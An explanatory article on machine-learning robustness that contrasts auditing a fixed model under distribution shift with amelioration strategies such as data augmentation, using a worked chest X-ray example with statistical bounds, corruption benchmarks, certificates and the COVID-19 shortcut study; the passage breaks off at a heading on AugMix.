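# Testing robustness in an audit and improving it with amelioration strategies

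## Robustness and the two questions asked about it

In machine learning, robustness is the stability of a model's performance when the conditions of its use change. A program that reads chest X-rays well in the hospital where its developers built it may read them badly in another, where the machines and patients differ. A hospital manager about to buy the program needs a robustness audit, which tests whether the program, as it stands, will work well on her wards. A developer who wants to make such programs more robust needs an amelioration strategy, a way of building models that improves on the usual way for given conditions of use. Both jobs involve running models on unfamiliar data, and people call a good result in either one "robust", so it is easy to confuse evidence that a particular model is robust with evidence that a strategy improves robustness.

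### Training data, test data and the data of real use

Supervised learning, the branch of machine learning discussed here, starts from examples with known answers, such as X-ray images paired with the patients' diagnoses. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs closely match the answers. Developers usually split their examples at random into three sets. They use the training data to fit the parameters and the validation data to choose settings that the algorithm does not adjust, such as the size of its adjustment steps. They keep the test data out of both steps so that the model's error on them can be used to estimate its error on new cases.

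The estimate holds only for new cases from the same distribution as the old ones. A distribution is, roughly, how often each kind of case occurs and with which answer. Statisticians use "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) for the assumption that every case is drawn separately from the same distribution, and a model with low error on new draws generalizes in the i.i.d. sense. But the data a model receives in use have their own distribution, called the deployment distribution. Any difference between it and the training distribution is a distribution shift.

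Test data can't reveal a shift, because they come from the same pool as the training data and share its oddities. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company collected healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the patients from the students almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption. A random test split would have confirmed the high score, but the classifier's ability to separate these two groups would not have helped with real patients.

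Shifts have different causes, and the textbook gives an example of each. Some are natural, as when a shop's recommendation system works all winter but keeps recommending Santa hats long after Christmas. Some are adversarial, as when spammers respond to an effective spam filter by writing messages unlike anything in its training data. Sometimes the model's own use causes the shift. Suppose a lender's model has learned that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender starts making decisions on that basis, applicants notice and soon all wear Oxfords. They haven't become more creditworthy, so their shoes no longer predict repayment.

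This last effect is called performative prediction, a term that *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced for predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict. It does not require anyone to game the system. For example, traffic forecasts lead drivers to change their routes, which makes the forecasts less accurate (*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, 2025). The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes D(θ) for the distribution that follows the deployment of a model with parameters θ, since the distribution can change with the model.

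These causes are not sharply distinct. Spammers also react to a deployed model, and according to the survey, adversarial attacks can be regarded as performative prediction. Several causes can also act at once. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the model is rarely the only thing changing the data, because seasons, policy changes and market forces change it too.

### A definition with four parts

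Researchers use the word "robust" for resistance to all of these shifts and for several other things, often without saying which they mean. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, proposed a definition broad enough to cover all these uses. They start from ordinary speech, in which people call a coffee machine "robust" without specifying the situations it has to cope with, so nobody can check the claim. A checkable claim has four parts.

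The robustness target is the thing that should stay stable. For a deployed model this is usually its performance in use, though Freiesleben and Grote also allow for other targets, such as a model's individual predictions or the explanations that accompany them. The robustness modifier is the thing that changes, most often the deployment distribution. The modifier domain is the set of changes that the claim covers. The tolerance is the largest change in the target that still counts as stable. Their definition then reads, in symbols:

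$$\text{for all } m \in D_M: \quad d_T\big(T,\ T|_{do(M=m)}\big) \le \alpha_T$$

Here T is the target, M the modifier, D_M the domain and α_T the tolerance, and d_T measures the distance between two values of the target. The formula means that, for every setting m in the domain, the distance between the target's current value and its value after someone sets the modifier to m is at most the tolerance. The "do" comes from the theory of causality and marks an intervention, a deliberate setting of M. A model is robust if its performance would stay within tolerance under the intervention, even if nobody ever carries it out.

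In an invented example, an X-ray model is right on 92% of images from the make of device that supplied its training data. The hospital sets a tolerance of 3 percentage points and a domain of four other makes, on which the model scores 91%, 90%, 93% and 85%. The average drop is a little over 2 points, which is within the tolerance. The model still fails, because the formula begins "for all" and accuracy drops 7 points on the last make. Freiesleben and Grote draw attention to this feature when they compare robustness with uncertainty quantification, the practice of estimating how unsure one should be about a result. Uncertainty quantification gives likely scenarios more weight than unlikely ones, whereas a robustness claim treats every scenario in the domain equally. A single bad scenario is enough to make the claim false, and the verdict is yes or no.

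Because the formula measures distance, it counts improvements as well as declines. If a fifth device produced such clean images that the model scored 97% on it, the change would be 5 points and the model would fail despite having improved. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) restates the definition so that only degradation below the permitted level counts. A buyer would surely prefer this version, and it is the natural reading for performance. The two-sided version makes more sense for other targets, such as an explanation that should not change in any direction.

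The mathematics does not determine what goes in the four slots. Even "performance" requires choosing a measure. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) observe in *Lost in Vagueness* that a filter selecting safe videos for children had better lose some harmless videos than let a harmful one through, while a shop trying to spot shoplifters may accept false alarms to catch most of them. A model's performance could hold steady by one of these standards and fall by the other. Tolerance also depends on the stakes. Freiesleben and Grote would allow far less change in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that flags emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Regulators have mostly left the slots empty. The European Union's AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness from high-risk systems, but Tamponi and colleagues complain that it provides no metrics or thresholds for judging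 whether a level is appropriate.

### Testing a model and improving the way models are made

Freiesleben and Grote use these terms to distinguish testing robustness from improving it. Their running example is a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

An auditor can test the finished model's robustness by running it on images from other X-ray devices. The model's parameters stay the same during the test, and only the source of the images changes. If performance is similarly high across devices, the auditor can be more confident about using the model in clinics.

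Now suppose performance drops on some of the devices that matter. The developers then have to train a new model and need to know what to change. They may know from earlier experiments that a certain kind of data augmentation helps. Data augmentation means adding transformed copies of the training examples to the training data, and in this case the transformation changes the background of the X-ray images. Freiesleben and Grote advise the developers to use it if they expect images from such devices. This is an example of improving robustness, and the augmentation is an amelioration strategy, meaning a modelling choice that improves performance over a default choice, given a deployment distribution. The default here is the same training procedure without the changed backgrounds. "Training procedure" covers everything that produces a model, from data preparation to the random seed that fixes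 the chance elements of training.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 74 publications to work out what a framework for robustness audits should support, also separates checks on a trained model from techniques meant to make models more robust. It treats an audit as more than a test. A test yields observations, such as accuracy under a given amount of image noise. The auditor has to judge whether all the available evidence, which can include documentation and monitoring records as well as test results, is enough to support a stated claim, and has to state explicitly how far that judgement applies.

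In terms of target and modifier, an audit and a study of an amelioration strategy have the same target, deployment performance, but swap the other roles.

| | Robustness audit | Amelioration study |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The model | The deployment distribution |
| Varied | The deployment distribution | The modelling choice |
| Hoped-for result | Little change in performance | A large gain in performance |
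| Object judged | One trained model | A strategy within a training procedure |
| Comparison made | The same model under original and changed conditions | Models made with the strategy and models made by default, under the same conditions |
| Form of the conclusion | "This model stays within the tolerance across this domain", yes or no | "For this deployment distribution, the strategy adds so much over the default" |

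The shared vocabulary can be misleading in the row on hoped-for results. Freiesleben and Grote count modelling choices among the possible modifiers, so their definition applies to the right-hand column too. But a "robust" outcome there would mean that performance barely changes whether or not the developers use the strategy, which would make the strategy useless.

The two conclusions can also differ. The invented X-ray model scored 92% on the original device and 85% on the worst of the others. Suppose the developers retrain it with augmented backgrounds and the new model scores 92% and 88%. The strategy has gained 3 points on the difficult device, which is a success by the standard of the right-hand column. But the new model still scores 4 points lower there than on the original device, which exceeds the tolerance of 3, so it fails the audit as the old one did. Another team's model might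 pass the same audit without any amelioration strategy.

Performative prediction complicates both amelioration studies and audits. An amelioration study needs one deployment distribution on which to compare the model made with the strategy and the model made by default. If each model changes the behaviour of the people it is used on, the two models will face different distributions, D(θ) and D(θ′), and there is no single distribution to hold fixed. An audit has a similar problem, because before release nobody has data from the distribution that the release will cause. The usual remedy is to retrain on newer data, but Freiesleben and Grote point out that the retrained model then changes the distribution again. Equilibria exist in which a model performs well on the distribution it causes, but only under demanding conditions.

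### Why a robust model must first be a good one, and why no good model is robust to everything

A model can satisfy the formula and still be worthless. One that ignores the X-ray and tosses a coin has an expected accuracy of 50% on old and new devices, in summer and winter, and however patients behave. No shift can change that accuracy, so the model satisfies the formula for any domain with a tolerance of zero.

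The definition measures only change from a starting point, so ordinary test performance has to show whether that starting point was good. Freiesleben and Grote call i.i.d. generalization necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and remark that for a model without it, robustness is "the least of its problems". Tamponi and colleagues include the same condition in their account. Their assessor starts with a fully trained and tested system whose performance under standard conditions is known, and measures deviations from that baseline.

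The coin is an exception to a general rule. Dive into Deep Learning describes a classifier that tells cats from dogs, and a shift in which the pictures stay the same but all the labels flip, so that every "cat" becomes a "dog". The shift cannot be detected from the pictures alone. A model that was right on 92% of them is now right on 8%. In general, an accuracy of a becomes 1 − a, so accuracy stays the same only if it was one half, as it is for the coin. Any two-way classifier that does better than chance therefore has at least one shift that pushes its accuracy below chance, and no training can remove that shift. Freiesleben and Grote make the point more broadly with the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory, and conclude that universal modifier domains make little sense.

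In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) reached a related limit for individual predictions. Suppose that whenever a classifier labels an image a stop sign, it must give the same label to every image within some fixed distance, however small. Suppose also that any realistic image can be morphed into any other in tiny steps, with only realistic images along the way. In a sequence from a stop sign to a speed limit sign, each image would then lie within the fixed distance of the one before it and have to get the same label, so the classifier must label either every realistic image a stop sign or none. The distance could instead shrink for images near the boundary between two labels, but Hornischer thinks this probably asks too little, since typical neural-network classifiers would then pass automatically, however badly they were trained. He finds a probabilistic version more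 promising, in which most nearby images, rather than all of them, must keep the label.

A sensible domain for a pet-photo service leaves out changes the service does not need protection against, such as all cats becoming dogs. Whoever defines the domain has to choose which changes to include by asking which might really occur and which of those would do the most harm. This choice also limits what the evidence can support. Owotogbe and colleagues give the example of a claim that an image classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy under random pixel noise of a stated severity. Test results that support this claim do not show that the classifier is robust to fog.

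## How a fixed model is audited for robustness

In a robustness audit, an auditor tests one claim about one trained model and reaches a verdict on it. She must first specify which model, which conditions and how large a drop in performance the claim covers, before she sees any results that could influence those choices. Running the model on test images takes less time than this preparation.

### What to settle before the test

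The auditor first fixes the exact version of the model, which consists of the parameter file, the software that crops and rescales each X-ray, and the threshold above which a score counts as a diagnosis. Changing any of these can change the answers. A published description of how the model was made is no substitute for the model itself. Alex DeGrave, who tested COVID-19 X-ray models at the University of Washington, says in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers tend to share directions for making their models instead of the models themselves. Because training involves chance, the same directions can lead to a range of models. To find out how much this matters, Ben Braiek and Khomh describe retraining the model several times with different random seeds and comparing the copies under stress tests. If the copies disagree,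 a pass for one of them is poor evidence about the others.

Next she writes down the claim, which for the X-ray model might read, "On each make of device that the hospital uses, accuracy on adult chest X-rays is at most 5 percentage points below the 92% measured on the original device." Accuracy can mislead if the mix of patients varies. Where only 5% of patients are ill, a program that labels everyone healthy is 95% accurate. A real clinical claim would therefore include separate minimum accuracies for ill and healthy patients. The example below uses overall accuracy and assumes the same mix of patients on every device.

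Freiesleben and Grote suggest choosing the test conditions by asking whether to expect natural shifts, adversarial shifts or shifts caused by the model itself where the model will be used. The auditor needs cases from several seasons or years if the data change over time, and simulated attacks if people will try to fool the model.

Auditors then use knowledge of the subject to fill in the details. In the X-ray case, devices belong on the list because an image's contrast and sharpness depend on the machine and its settings, so they change when the hospital buys a new machine. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, demonstrate that a model can use contrast and sharpness as a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. For other kinds of image, lighting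 belongs on the list. Freiesleben and Grote recall a model that had graded diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists, but in a field study in Thailand could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor.

The hospital sets the tolerance in advance as well. It must base the number on the consequences of error, because the EU's AI Act sets no threshold. If a device is used on 10,000 patients a year, a drop of 5 percentage points means up to 500 more wrong answers a year, and someone at the hospital should be prepared to defend that figure.

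The auditor gathers data only after this. She needs images that represent what each device will produce in ordinary use, with diagnoses that do not depend on the model's output. If the model rejects some images as unreadable, she has to count them, because dropping them would make a model like the one in Thailand look far better than it was. She also needs independent cases. Four hundred images from 100 patients carry less information than one image from each of 400 patients, and the usual formulas for sampling error assume one image per patient.

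### Three devices and a floor of 87%

Suppose the hospital has three devices, A, B and C. With a baseline of 92% and a tolerance of 5 points, the model's accuracy must not fall below 87% on any of them. The auditor runs the model on 400 images from each device and finds accuracies of 93%, 89% and 83%.

These figures come from samples, and another 400 images would give slightly different ones. The auditor allows for this with a one-sided 95% bound. For an observed accuracy p̂ on n images, a common approximation is

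$$\hat p \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

with the minus sign for a lower bound and the plus sign for an upper bound. A lower bound calculated in this way lies above the true accuracy in about 5% of samples. For device B the square root comes to 1.56 points, so the lower bound is 89 − 1.645 × 1.56, or 86.4%.

She also fixed the decision rule in advance. The model passes on a device if the lower bound is at least 87% and fails if the upper bound is below 87%. Otherwise there is no verdict.

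| Device | Images | Accuracy | Bound that decides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 93% | at least 90.9% | Pass |
| B | 400 | 89% | at least 86.4% | No verdict |
| C | 400 | 83% | at most 86.1% | Fail |
| B, larger sample | 1,600 | 89% | at least 87.7% | Pass |

Device B is the awkward case. Its observed accuracy is above the floor, and a careless auditor would pass it. But a true accuracy of 86.5% could easily have produced 89% in a sample of 400. With 1,600 images the margin of error halves, and the same 89% is enough. (Exact binomial bounds differ from the ones in the table by less than half a point and lead to the same verdicts.)

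The sample size therefore has to suit the margin. If the true accuracy on B is 89%, the model has a little over one chance in three of passing with 400 images and about four in five with 1,600. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how sharply the required sample can grow as the margin shrinks. It studies models that answer only when they seem reliable enough and refer other cases to a human, and calculates how many answered cases are needed to guarantee that at least 90% of the answers are right, with a 5% risk of a false guarantee. If the true error rate is 5%, 179 cases give an 80% chance of obtaining the guarantee. Giving each of fifty separate groups the same chance, with the 5% risk shared among them, takes 450 cases per group. If the error rate is 9%, just inside the limit, each group needs 13,407. In practice, an audit may be unable to pass a model that barely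 meets its standard.

Adding images from device B until the bound is above the floor would raise the risk of a false pass above 5%, because each new check is another chance of a lucky result. The auditor can avoid this by planning the second round before the first and requiring stronger evidence in both. With 97.5% bounds instead of 95%, the larger sample from B gives a lower bound of 87.5%, which is still a pass.

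The claim covered every device the hospital uses, so the model fails the audit because of C. The hospital could buy the model for A and B alone if it really took C out of service, but it would then be choosing its devices after seeing the results. Under the original claim, the model could pass wrongly only if a device that was truly below the floor passed, and the risk of that was at most 5%. If the hospital instead keeps whichever devices pass, each of the three is a separate opportunity for error. To account for this, Priye and colleagues divide the permitted risk among the groups. With a third of the 5% for each device, the lower bound for A is 90.3%, so A still passes.

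The hospital must not raise the allowed drop to 10 points after seeing C's result. Even if it did, C would not pass. The floor would fall to 82%, which is still above C's lower bound of 79.9%, so the result would change from a failure to no verdict.

### Data from new sites

In the example, the auditor tests the model on real images from each device. Such data are the best evidence when they exist, because the auditor doesn't have to guess what a new hospital's images will look like.

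DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used this method on models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, after other researchers had reported excellent results. Most of the published models were unavailable, so DeGrave and colleagues trained their own in the same way on a similar dataset. All the positive images came from a repository of 408 X-rays collected from scientific papers and websites, and all the negative images came from a repository of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources, medical or not, therefore separated patients with COVID-19 from those without it perfectly.

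They also built a second dataset that looked safer. It contained 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the same region of Spain, though the positives came from several hospitals and the negatives from one. They trained models on each dataset, then tested them on held-out images from the same dataset (the internal test) and on images from the other (the external test).

DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Average AUCs were 0.992 and 0.995 on the internal tests, but 0.76 and 0.70 on the external tests. They describe the models trained on the first dataset as losing half of their predictive performance, which makes sense if performance is measured from 0.5, since a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removes about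 half of the advantage over guessing. The study set no tolerance for lost performance, but a clinical tolerance would be very unlikely to allow such a drop.

Across retrained copies, the internal AUC had a standard deviation of at most 0.006, while the external AUC had one of 0.04 or 0.05. Copies that looked nearly identical on the internal test could differ noticeably at a new site, which is a good reason to insist on auditing the exact version of the model. DeGrave and colleagues tested models that represent a general approach, hundreds of them according to Physics World, so a hospital with one particular model would still have to audit that one. Allen School (2021), the university department's account of the work, mentions evidence that several hospitals had installed one of the published models, COVID-Net, though it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

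DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drop. Simpler models showed the same gap, so excess model complexity did not explain it. Images in scientific papers tend to show obvious cases, so the two datasets might have defined the disease differently. To test this, the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the models highlighted the lungs in some images, but also image edges, arrows and laterality markers, the letters that mark which side is left. The researchers then swapped the markers in one pair of images. Giving the negative image the positive image's marker raised the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about even. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect.

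An external test can also miss a shortcut that works at both sites. Patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, and models could recognise a patient's sex equally well in either. If sex or positioning is associated with the disease in the same way at both hospitals, a model that relies on it will do well on the external test. DeGrave and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine what a model relies on as well as how it scores.

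If the audit claims only that the model is accurate at the listed sites, a shortcut that works at all of them is no objection. But the shortcut may fail at an unlisted site, so passing the audit doesn't show that the model is accurate there. Inspecting the model's reasons helps the auditor find conditions she left out and ought to test. It can't replace the test, because a model with sensible reasons may still be inaccurate on a machine that produces blurry images.

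### Corruptions made on purpose

Auditors rarely have real data from every relevant condition, so they can distort the data they have. For example, Ben Braiek and Khomh describe imitating snow cover by turning patches of ordinary traffic sign photographs white. They regard such distortions as proxies for unforeseen shifts and as a common standard for comparing models.

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, is the standard battery of this kind. It takes the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and applies 15 corruptions to them, among them noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The usual summary is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let E be a model's error rate, f the model under test, c a corruption and s its severity. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, serves as the reference:

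$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

For each corruption, the auditor adds up the model's error rates over the five severities and divides the result by AlexNet's sum. The mCE is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's sum keeps corruptions that are hard for every model from dominating the average.

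An average is useful for ranking models, but it can hide a failure in a single condition, which is what an auditor is looking for. Suppose AlexNet is wrong 80% of the time on each of four corruptions. A model with an error rate of 34% on all four has a ratio of 0.425 on each, so its mCE is 0.425. A second model has an error rate of 20% on three of them and 76% in fog. Its ratios are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.95, so its mCE is also 0.425. The owner of a self-driving car could not tell from the mCE that the second model is useless in fog. An auditor should therefore compare the error rate in each condition with the floor and ignore the average.

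The mCE also measures the wrong quantity for an audit, because it measures how often a model errs under corruption and a robustness claim is about how much worse the model gets. If fog raises one model's error rate from 5% to 20% and another's from 19% to 20%, both get the same score for fog, although the first lost 15 points and the second lost one. Hendrycks and Dietterich have a relative version that subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing. Effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, addresses a related problem. For an audit, plain accuracies next to a floor are more useful than any of these measures.

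Synthetic corruptions are easy to produce, repeatable and exactly adjustable. An auditor can use them to find the level of blur at which accuracy crosses 87%, which she could never do by borrowing machines. Before she counts a pass on simulated fog as a pass in real fog, she should check against some real foggy photographs that the simulation is as hard for the model.

### Searching for the worst case

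An auditor can also use an algorithm to find the conditions under which a model performs worst. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) presents a method for doing this with existing test data. The auditor specifies which features may shift and which stay fixed. In a hospital, for instance, the way doctors order tests might change while the patients remain the same. She also limits how extreme the shift may be by setting a minimum size for the part of the data to be considered. The method then looks for the part of at least that size on which the model performs worst, and estimates its performance there.

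Suppose the X-ray model's 92% accuracy combines 95% on images from the X-ray room, which make up four fifths of the total, and 80% on images that nurses take at the bedside with a portable machine. If the new population can resemble any selection of at least 40% of the old data, the worst selection contains all the bedside images and an equal number from the X-ray room. Accuracy on it is 87.5%, just above the floor. If the limit is 25%, bedside images can make up four fifths of the selection, and accuracy falls to 83%. The model drops below the floor once bedside images exceed about 53% of the total, a share the hospital can compare with its plans for the next flu season.

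Here the groups were known in advance. The method is more useful when the model performs poorly on a combination of age, ward and test results that nobody thought to list. It needs no new data, but reweighting old images can only simulate changes such as a hospital taking more bedside X-rays, not one using a device that none of the images came from.

In an adversarial test, the auditor limits how much a single input may change, for example to a barely visible adjustment of each pixel in an image, and an algorithm searches within that limit for a version that the model gets wrong. Freiesleben and Grote mention attacks that add noise invisible to humans and make a model classify harmless moles as malignant with high confidence. Attackers may succeed even when the model's parameters are secret and they can only submit images and read the answers, because an attack built against one model often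 works on another.

A successful adversarial attack is more informative than a failed one. Suppose the model is right on 368 of 400 images, and the attack finds a harmful change for 60 of those 368. The model's accuracy against the best possible attack is then at most 308 out of 400, or 77%, on this sample. Anyone can confirm this by checking the 60 altered images. If the attack finds nothing, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak, and the auditor can't tell which from the result alone.

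An audit that finds no failures is only as reliable as its search for them, and the tools used to search become outdated. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 such tools on GitHub. Developers had changed the main code of only five in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. The inactive tools included CleverHans, a library for adversarial tests with more than 6,400 GitHub stars. An inactive tool may still run, but it won't include attacks invented since its last update. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the tool's version and software environment so that later readers can judge how strong the search was.

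### Certificates

A certificate is a proof, under stated assumptions, that no change of a certain kind can cause the damage in question, including changes that no one thought to try in an adversarial test.

Randomized smoothing provides such proofs for small changes to single images. It replaces the model with a vote. The computer makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most frequent label. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning label comes up on a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then the vote gives the same label to every image closer to the original than

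$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Adding noise to a slightly altered image produces nearly the same distribution of noisy copies as adding noise to the original. The label's share of the vote can therefore fall only gradually as the image changes, and it can't reach one half before the image has moved a distance R.

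With pixel values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the distance R is 0.32. Spread evenly over a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, this allows each pixel to change by just over a third of a grey level, out of 255. A new X-ray device alters contrast across the whole image by far more, so the certificate is useful against an attacker who makes tiny changes but irrelevant to devices A, B and C.

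The guarantee applies to the vote, so the auditor has to treat the vote as the model and measure its accuracy separately. The computer estimates p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. It also covers only whether the label stays the same, not whether it is correct, so an auditor should count only the images that the vote labels correctly and for which R is large enough.

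Statistical certificates concern populations instead of single images. The lower bound of 90.9% for device A is a simple example. Priye and colleagues use an exact version, in which the auditor calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were right at the limit, and grants the certificate if that probability is small enough. Very small samples therefore can't pass. With a floor of 87% and a 5% risk, the smallest sample that can pass is 22 images with no errors. With 21 images, a model at the floor would get a perfect score 5.4% of the time, which exceeds the 5% risk.

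Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. It assigns each case a set of labels, such as "COVID-19 or pneumonia", and makes the sets large enough to include the true label in, say, at least 90% of cases. According to *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026), the guarantee holds however bad the model is and however different its training data were, as long as the set sizes are calibrated on labelled cases from the population where the model will be used. A bad model gets large sets, so a hospital could reach 90% with a model whose sets include every possible label half of the time. The guarantee is therefore little evidence that accuracy has held up.

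The coverage guarantee is also an average. Zhou and colleagues imagine a model that has memorised 90% of the cases in a population, and reaches 90% coverage by including the right label for all of those cases and missing it for all the others. As with corruptions, the remedy is to require the guarantee in each group that matters, which, as Priye and colleagues calculated, requires more data for every group.

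### What justifies a pass

Each of these methods produces a number that the auditor compares with a floor, and the value of that comparison depends on the choice of data, domain and tolerance. The data have to represent the conditions named in the claim. If device A's 400 images all came from its best-trained technician, the bound of 90.9% applies only to that technician's images. The auditor also has to justify the tolerance and the domain, including why these devices and patients are the ones that matter and why leaving out others is harmless. An auditor can make almost any model pass by choosing easy conditions or a low floor, and the calculations will look just as sound.

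The auditor should write the limits into the verdict. For the hospital that retired device C, the verdict might read: "Version 2.1, on adult chest X-rays from devices A and B as the hospital now operates them, is at least 87% accurate." A reader can then see that the verdict does not cover children, device D or version 2.2.

An audit can't test for shifts that nobody foresaw, and these may be the most dangerous. An auditor in 2019, for example, would not have listed a pandemic. The verdict therefore holds only for the conditions audited, but it is still useful if the hospital can tell when it has left them. A bridge's 40-tonne rating is useful in the same way, because someone can weigh a lorry before it crosses. A change in the hospital's conditions is sometimes easy to notice, as when a new machine arrives. Ben Braiek and Khomh recommend software that recognises inputs unlike the training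 data, so that staff can disregard the model's answers on them.

Cases are harder when the inputs look the same but their meaning changes. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms. In 2020, a dry cough and a lost sense of smell were clear signs of the disease, but by late 2022 the virus had mutated and these symptoms had become less common among patients. A patient with a cough and a normal sense of smell was an ordinary input in both years, but the correct diagnosis may have changed.

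Priye and colleagues tested certificates in both situations, using a system that routes users' requests and guarantees that at least 90% of its answers are right. First they changed the mix of requests so that 30% fell outside what the system was meant to handle. With its old settings, only 75.3% of its answers were right. To correct for the change, they gave more weight to the kinds of case that had become more common. When they supplied the exact new proportions, 93.5% of the system's answers were right, but it answered only 45.5% of requests. When they estimated the proportions instead, it answered 68.7% of requests and was right on 86.7% of those, which fell short of the guarantee.

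Then they kept the requests the same but turned some of the system's confident correct answers into errors, as if the right answers had changed. Reweighting could not help, since the mix of requests was the same as before. When they altered 5% this way, fresh labels brought precision back to 91.3%, with the system answering about half of the requests. When they altered 10%, they could not obtain a certificate. They had also set up a monitor that checked the true answers for a small share of the traffic. With a shift of 2.5%, it detected the change only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks, so a hospital that relied on such a monitor could go on trusting a verdict long after it stopped being valid.

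## What amelioration strategies change, and what they assume

The X-ray model scored 83% on device C, below the 87% floor. To raise that score, its developers have to change the training procedure and train a new model. They can change the data, the objective (the quantity that training minimizes) or the architecture (the structure of the network), or they can keep updating the model after release. Each change helps only under certain conditions of use, and the developers usually have to assume that those conditions will hold.

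| Part changed | Example | What has to be true for it to help |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Add altered copies of the training images | The alterations leave the diagnosis intact and resemble the differences between devices |
| Objective | Train on the small pixel changes that hurt the model most | Attackers keep to changes of that kind |
| Objective | Train for the group of patients on which the model does worst | The developers know the groups, and new patients come from the same ones |
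| Architecture | Combine the outputs of several networks | The networks make different mistakes |
| Updating after deployment | Retrain on recent cases | The next cases resemble the recent ones |

Freiesleben and Grote use "amelioration strategy" for more than protection against natural shifts. Regularization, a family of techniques that keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its training sample, counts even when the deployment and training distributions are the same, as long as it yields better models under that distribution than the default would. Defences against adversarial examples also count. In that case an attacker determines the deployment distribution, and Freiesleben and Grote warn that common defences tend to work only against certain attacks.

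### Data augmentation

To augment their data, the developers first choose a transformation, such as a small rotation. They assume that it leaves the correct answer unchanged, so that a tilted X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 is still an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19. They add the transformed copies to the training data, each with the label of its original, and then train as before. With n images x, labels y, one copy t(x) of each image and a loss ℓ that is large when the model with parameters θ is badly wrong, training now minimizes

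$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(\theta;\,x_i,\,y_i)+\ell(\theta;\,t(x_i),\,y_i)\Big]$$

The assumption is visible in the formula, which has the same label for the original and the copy.

Changing the background of an X-ray can remove a shortcut, such as the laterality markers that influenced the COVID-19 models of DeGrave and colleagues. Suppose 1,000 positive images come from one source and 1,000 negative images from another, and each source has its own style of marker. A model that diagnoses by the marker is right on every training image, while one that diagnoses by the lungs is right on, say, 90%, so training favours the marker. The developers then add a copy of each image, with its lungs pasted onto the background of another image chosen at random from both sources. The marker matches the diagnosis on only half of these copies. Diagnosing by the marker is now right on 75% of the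 training images and diagnosing by the lungs is still right on 90%, so training favours the lungs.

The backgrounds must be chosen at random, because if positive lungs received backgrounds only from positive images, the marker would predict the diagnosis as well as before. If the originals stay in the training set, a model that can detect the seams left by the cutting could use the marker on the originals and the lungs on the copies, and be right 95% of the time. The developers can prevent this by training only on the copies, where the marker doesn't help predict the diagnosis.

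Even then, a new background removes only the shortcuts in the background. Contrast and sharpness, the shortcuts Zhang and colleagues studied, affect the lungs as much as the margins. According to the review of related work in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to isolate the lungs and another to classify them, and their experiments still pointed to a bias between databases. Developers who suspect that contrast is a shortcut would have to vary the contrast.

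Some transformations leave an image with a label that no longer fits it. COVID-19 can appear on an X-ray as faint, hazy patches. If the developers blur the copies until the patches vanish, those copies show apparently clear lungs labelled as ill, and the model can fit the labels only by using another cue, quite possibly a shortcut. Whether a transformation is safe also depends on the model's task. Mirroring an X-ray is harmless if the model has to say whether a patient has COVID-19, but it makes the label wrong if the model has to say which lung has collapsed.

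### AugMix, step by step

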